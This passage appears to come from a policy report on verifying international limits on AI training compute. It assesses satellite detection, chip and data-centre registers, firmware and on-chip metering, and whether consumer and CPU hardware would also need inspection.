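Satellite images would help only with the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Large sites often have rows of cooling towers, which are unusual on small buildings. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

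A site with 9,600 RTX 5090s would draw about 11 megawatts, close to the smallest size that satellites could recognise, and could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A 10-megawatt site with A100s could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 21% utilisation. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP against this hardware, but a site too small for them to recognise could exceed a limit of 10^24. Deliberate concealment would make even larger sites hard to find.

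### How well the proposed tools fit

Most verification tools were designed for AI chips. The table gives two reviews' ratings and an assessment of how well each tool suits other hardware. Scher and Thiergart use "high" for tools with no major technical obstacles and "medium" for those that need some innovation. They assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks, and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

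| Tool | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari | Fit with other hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | – | Available now | Good for large sites |
| Register of data centres | High, under 1 year | – | Good for CPU sites |
| Register of chips | High, under 1 year | Near-term | Useful for older accelerators, with gaps |
| Power monitoring | – | Available now for coarse detection | Shows that a site is busy, but not why |
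| Limits on network links | High, 1–2 years | Near-term | Poor |
| Secure add-on devices | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research | Possible for A100s, costly for weaker chips |
| Firmware restrictions | Medium, 2–5 years | – | Varies greatly by chip |
| Metering inside the chip | – | Needs research | Very poor for chips already sold |

On-chip metering would count a chip's operations with tamper-resistant circuits, which can't be added to a finished chip. For new chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread use. A secure device attached to an existing chip could monitor its data traffic instead, but fitting one to every V100 would cost a lot for little computing power, so a state might do better to destroy the V100s.

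Ansari notes that Trust Domain Extensions, an existing security feature of Intel server CPUs, could in principle isolate a whole training program and provide evidence of what ran, although researchers have repeatedly found flaws in an earlier Intel system. This evidence would cover only the protected programs, so the owner could still train a model outside them.

Restrictions on numerical precision would affect some chips much more than others. A V100 limited to 32-bit arithmetic would lose seven eighths of its peak speed, while LineShine would lose only about half. If 100,000 servers on 25-gigabit links could not use their matrix units, they would perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days instead of 7 × 10^24. Scher and Thiergart warn that firmware restrictions could be very difficult to secure on existing hardware because the owner physically controls it.

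Network monitoring fits this hardware better than network limits do. Scher and Thiergart's example limits a 128-chip group to 1 megabit per second, at which loading a large Llama model would take about 75 days. Such a limit would stop much of the normal work of cloud servers, which have to carry video and backups, and of supercomputers, which need their fast interconnects for simulations.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify detailed rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes requires special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust. It focuses on specialised AI hardware, so extending it to ordinary servers would probably take longer.

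### Is the remaining hardware worth inspecting?

Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their proposals because, they argue, covering it would require more precise methods and intrude on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. By their count, 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s in 8-bit integer arithmetic, so a treaty that covered tens of AI chips would also have to ensure that nobody had secretly gathered 100 gaming cards. Ansari cites a broader objection from Mueller, a researcher who considers AI computing a form of ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over all such systems.

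Koopmanschap and Barten also set CPUs and gaming cards aside, but they expect better algorithms and low-bandwidth training to make violations possible at smaller sites and on consumer hardware. Harack and colleagues plan for that possibility by assuming that training can be spread across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ansari says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

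Whatever limit a treaty sets, weak hardware will become harder to ignore as training takes less compute. At the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in 1.3 to 2.2 years. Training it on El Capitan would then take 0.3% of a year instead of 3.4%, so to rule out the same model, inspectors would need records with a tenth as much time unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will work forever and see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.
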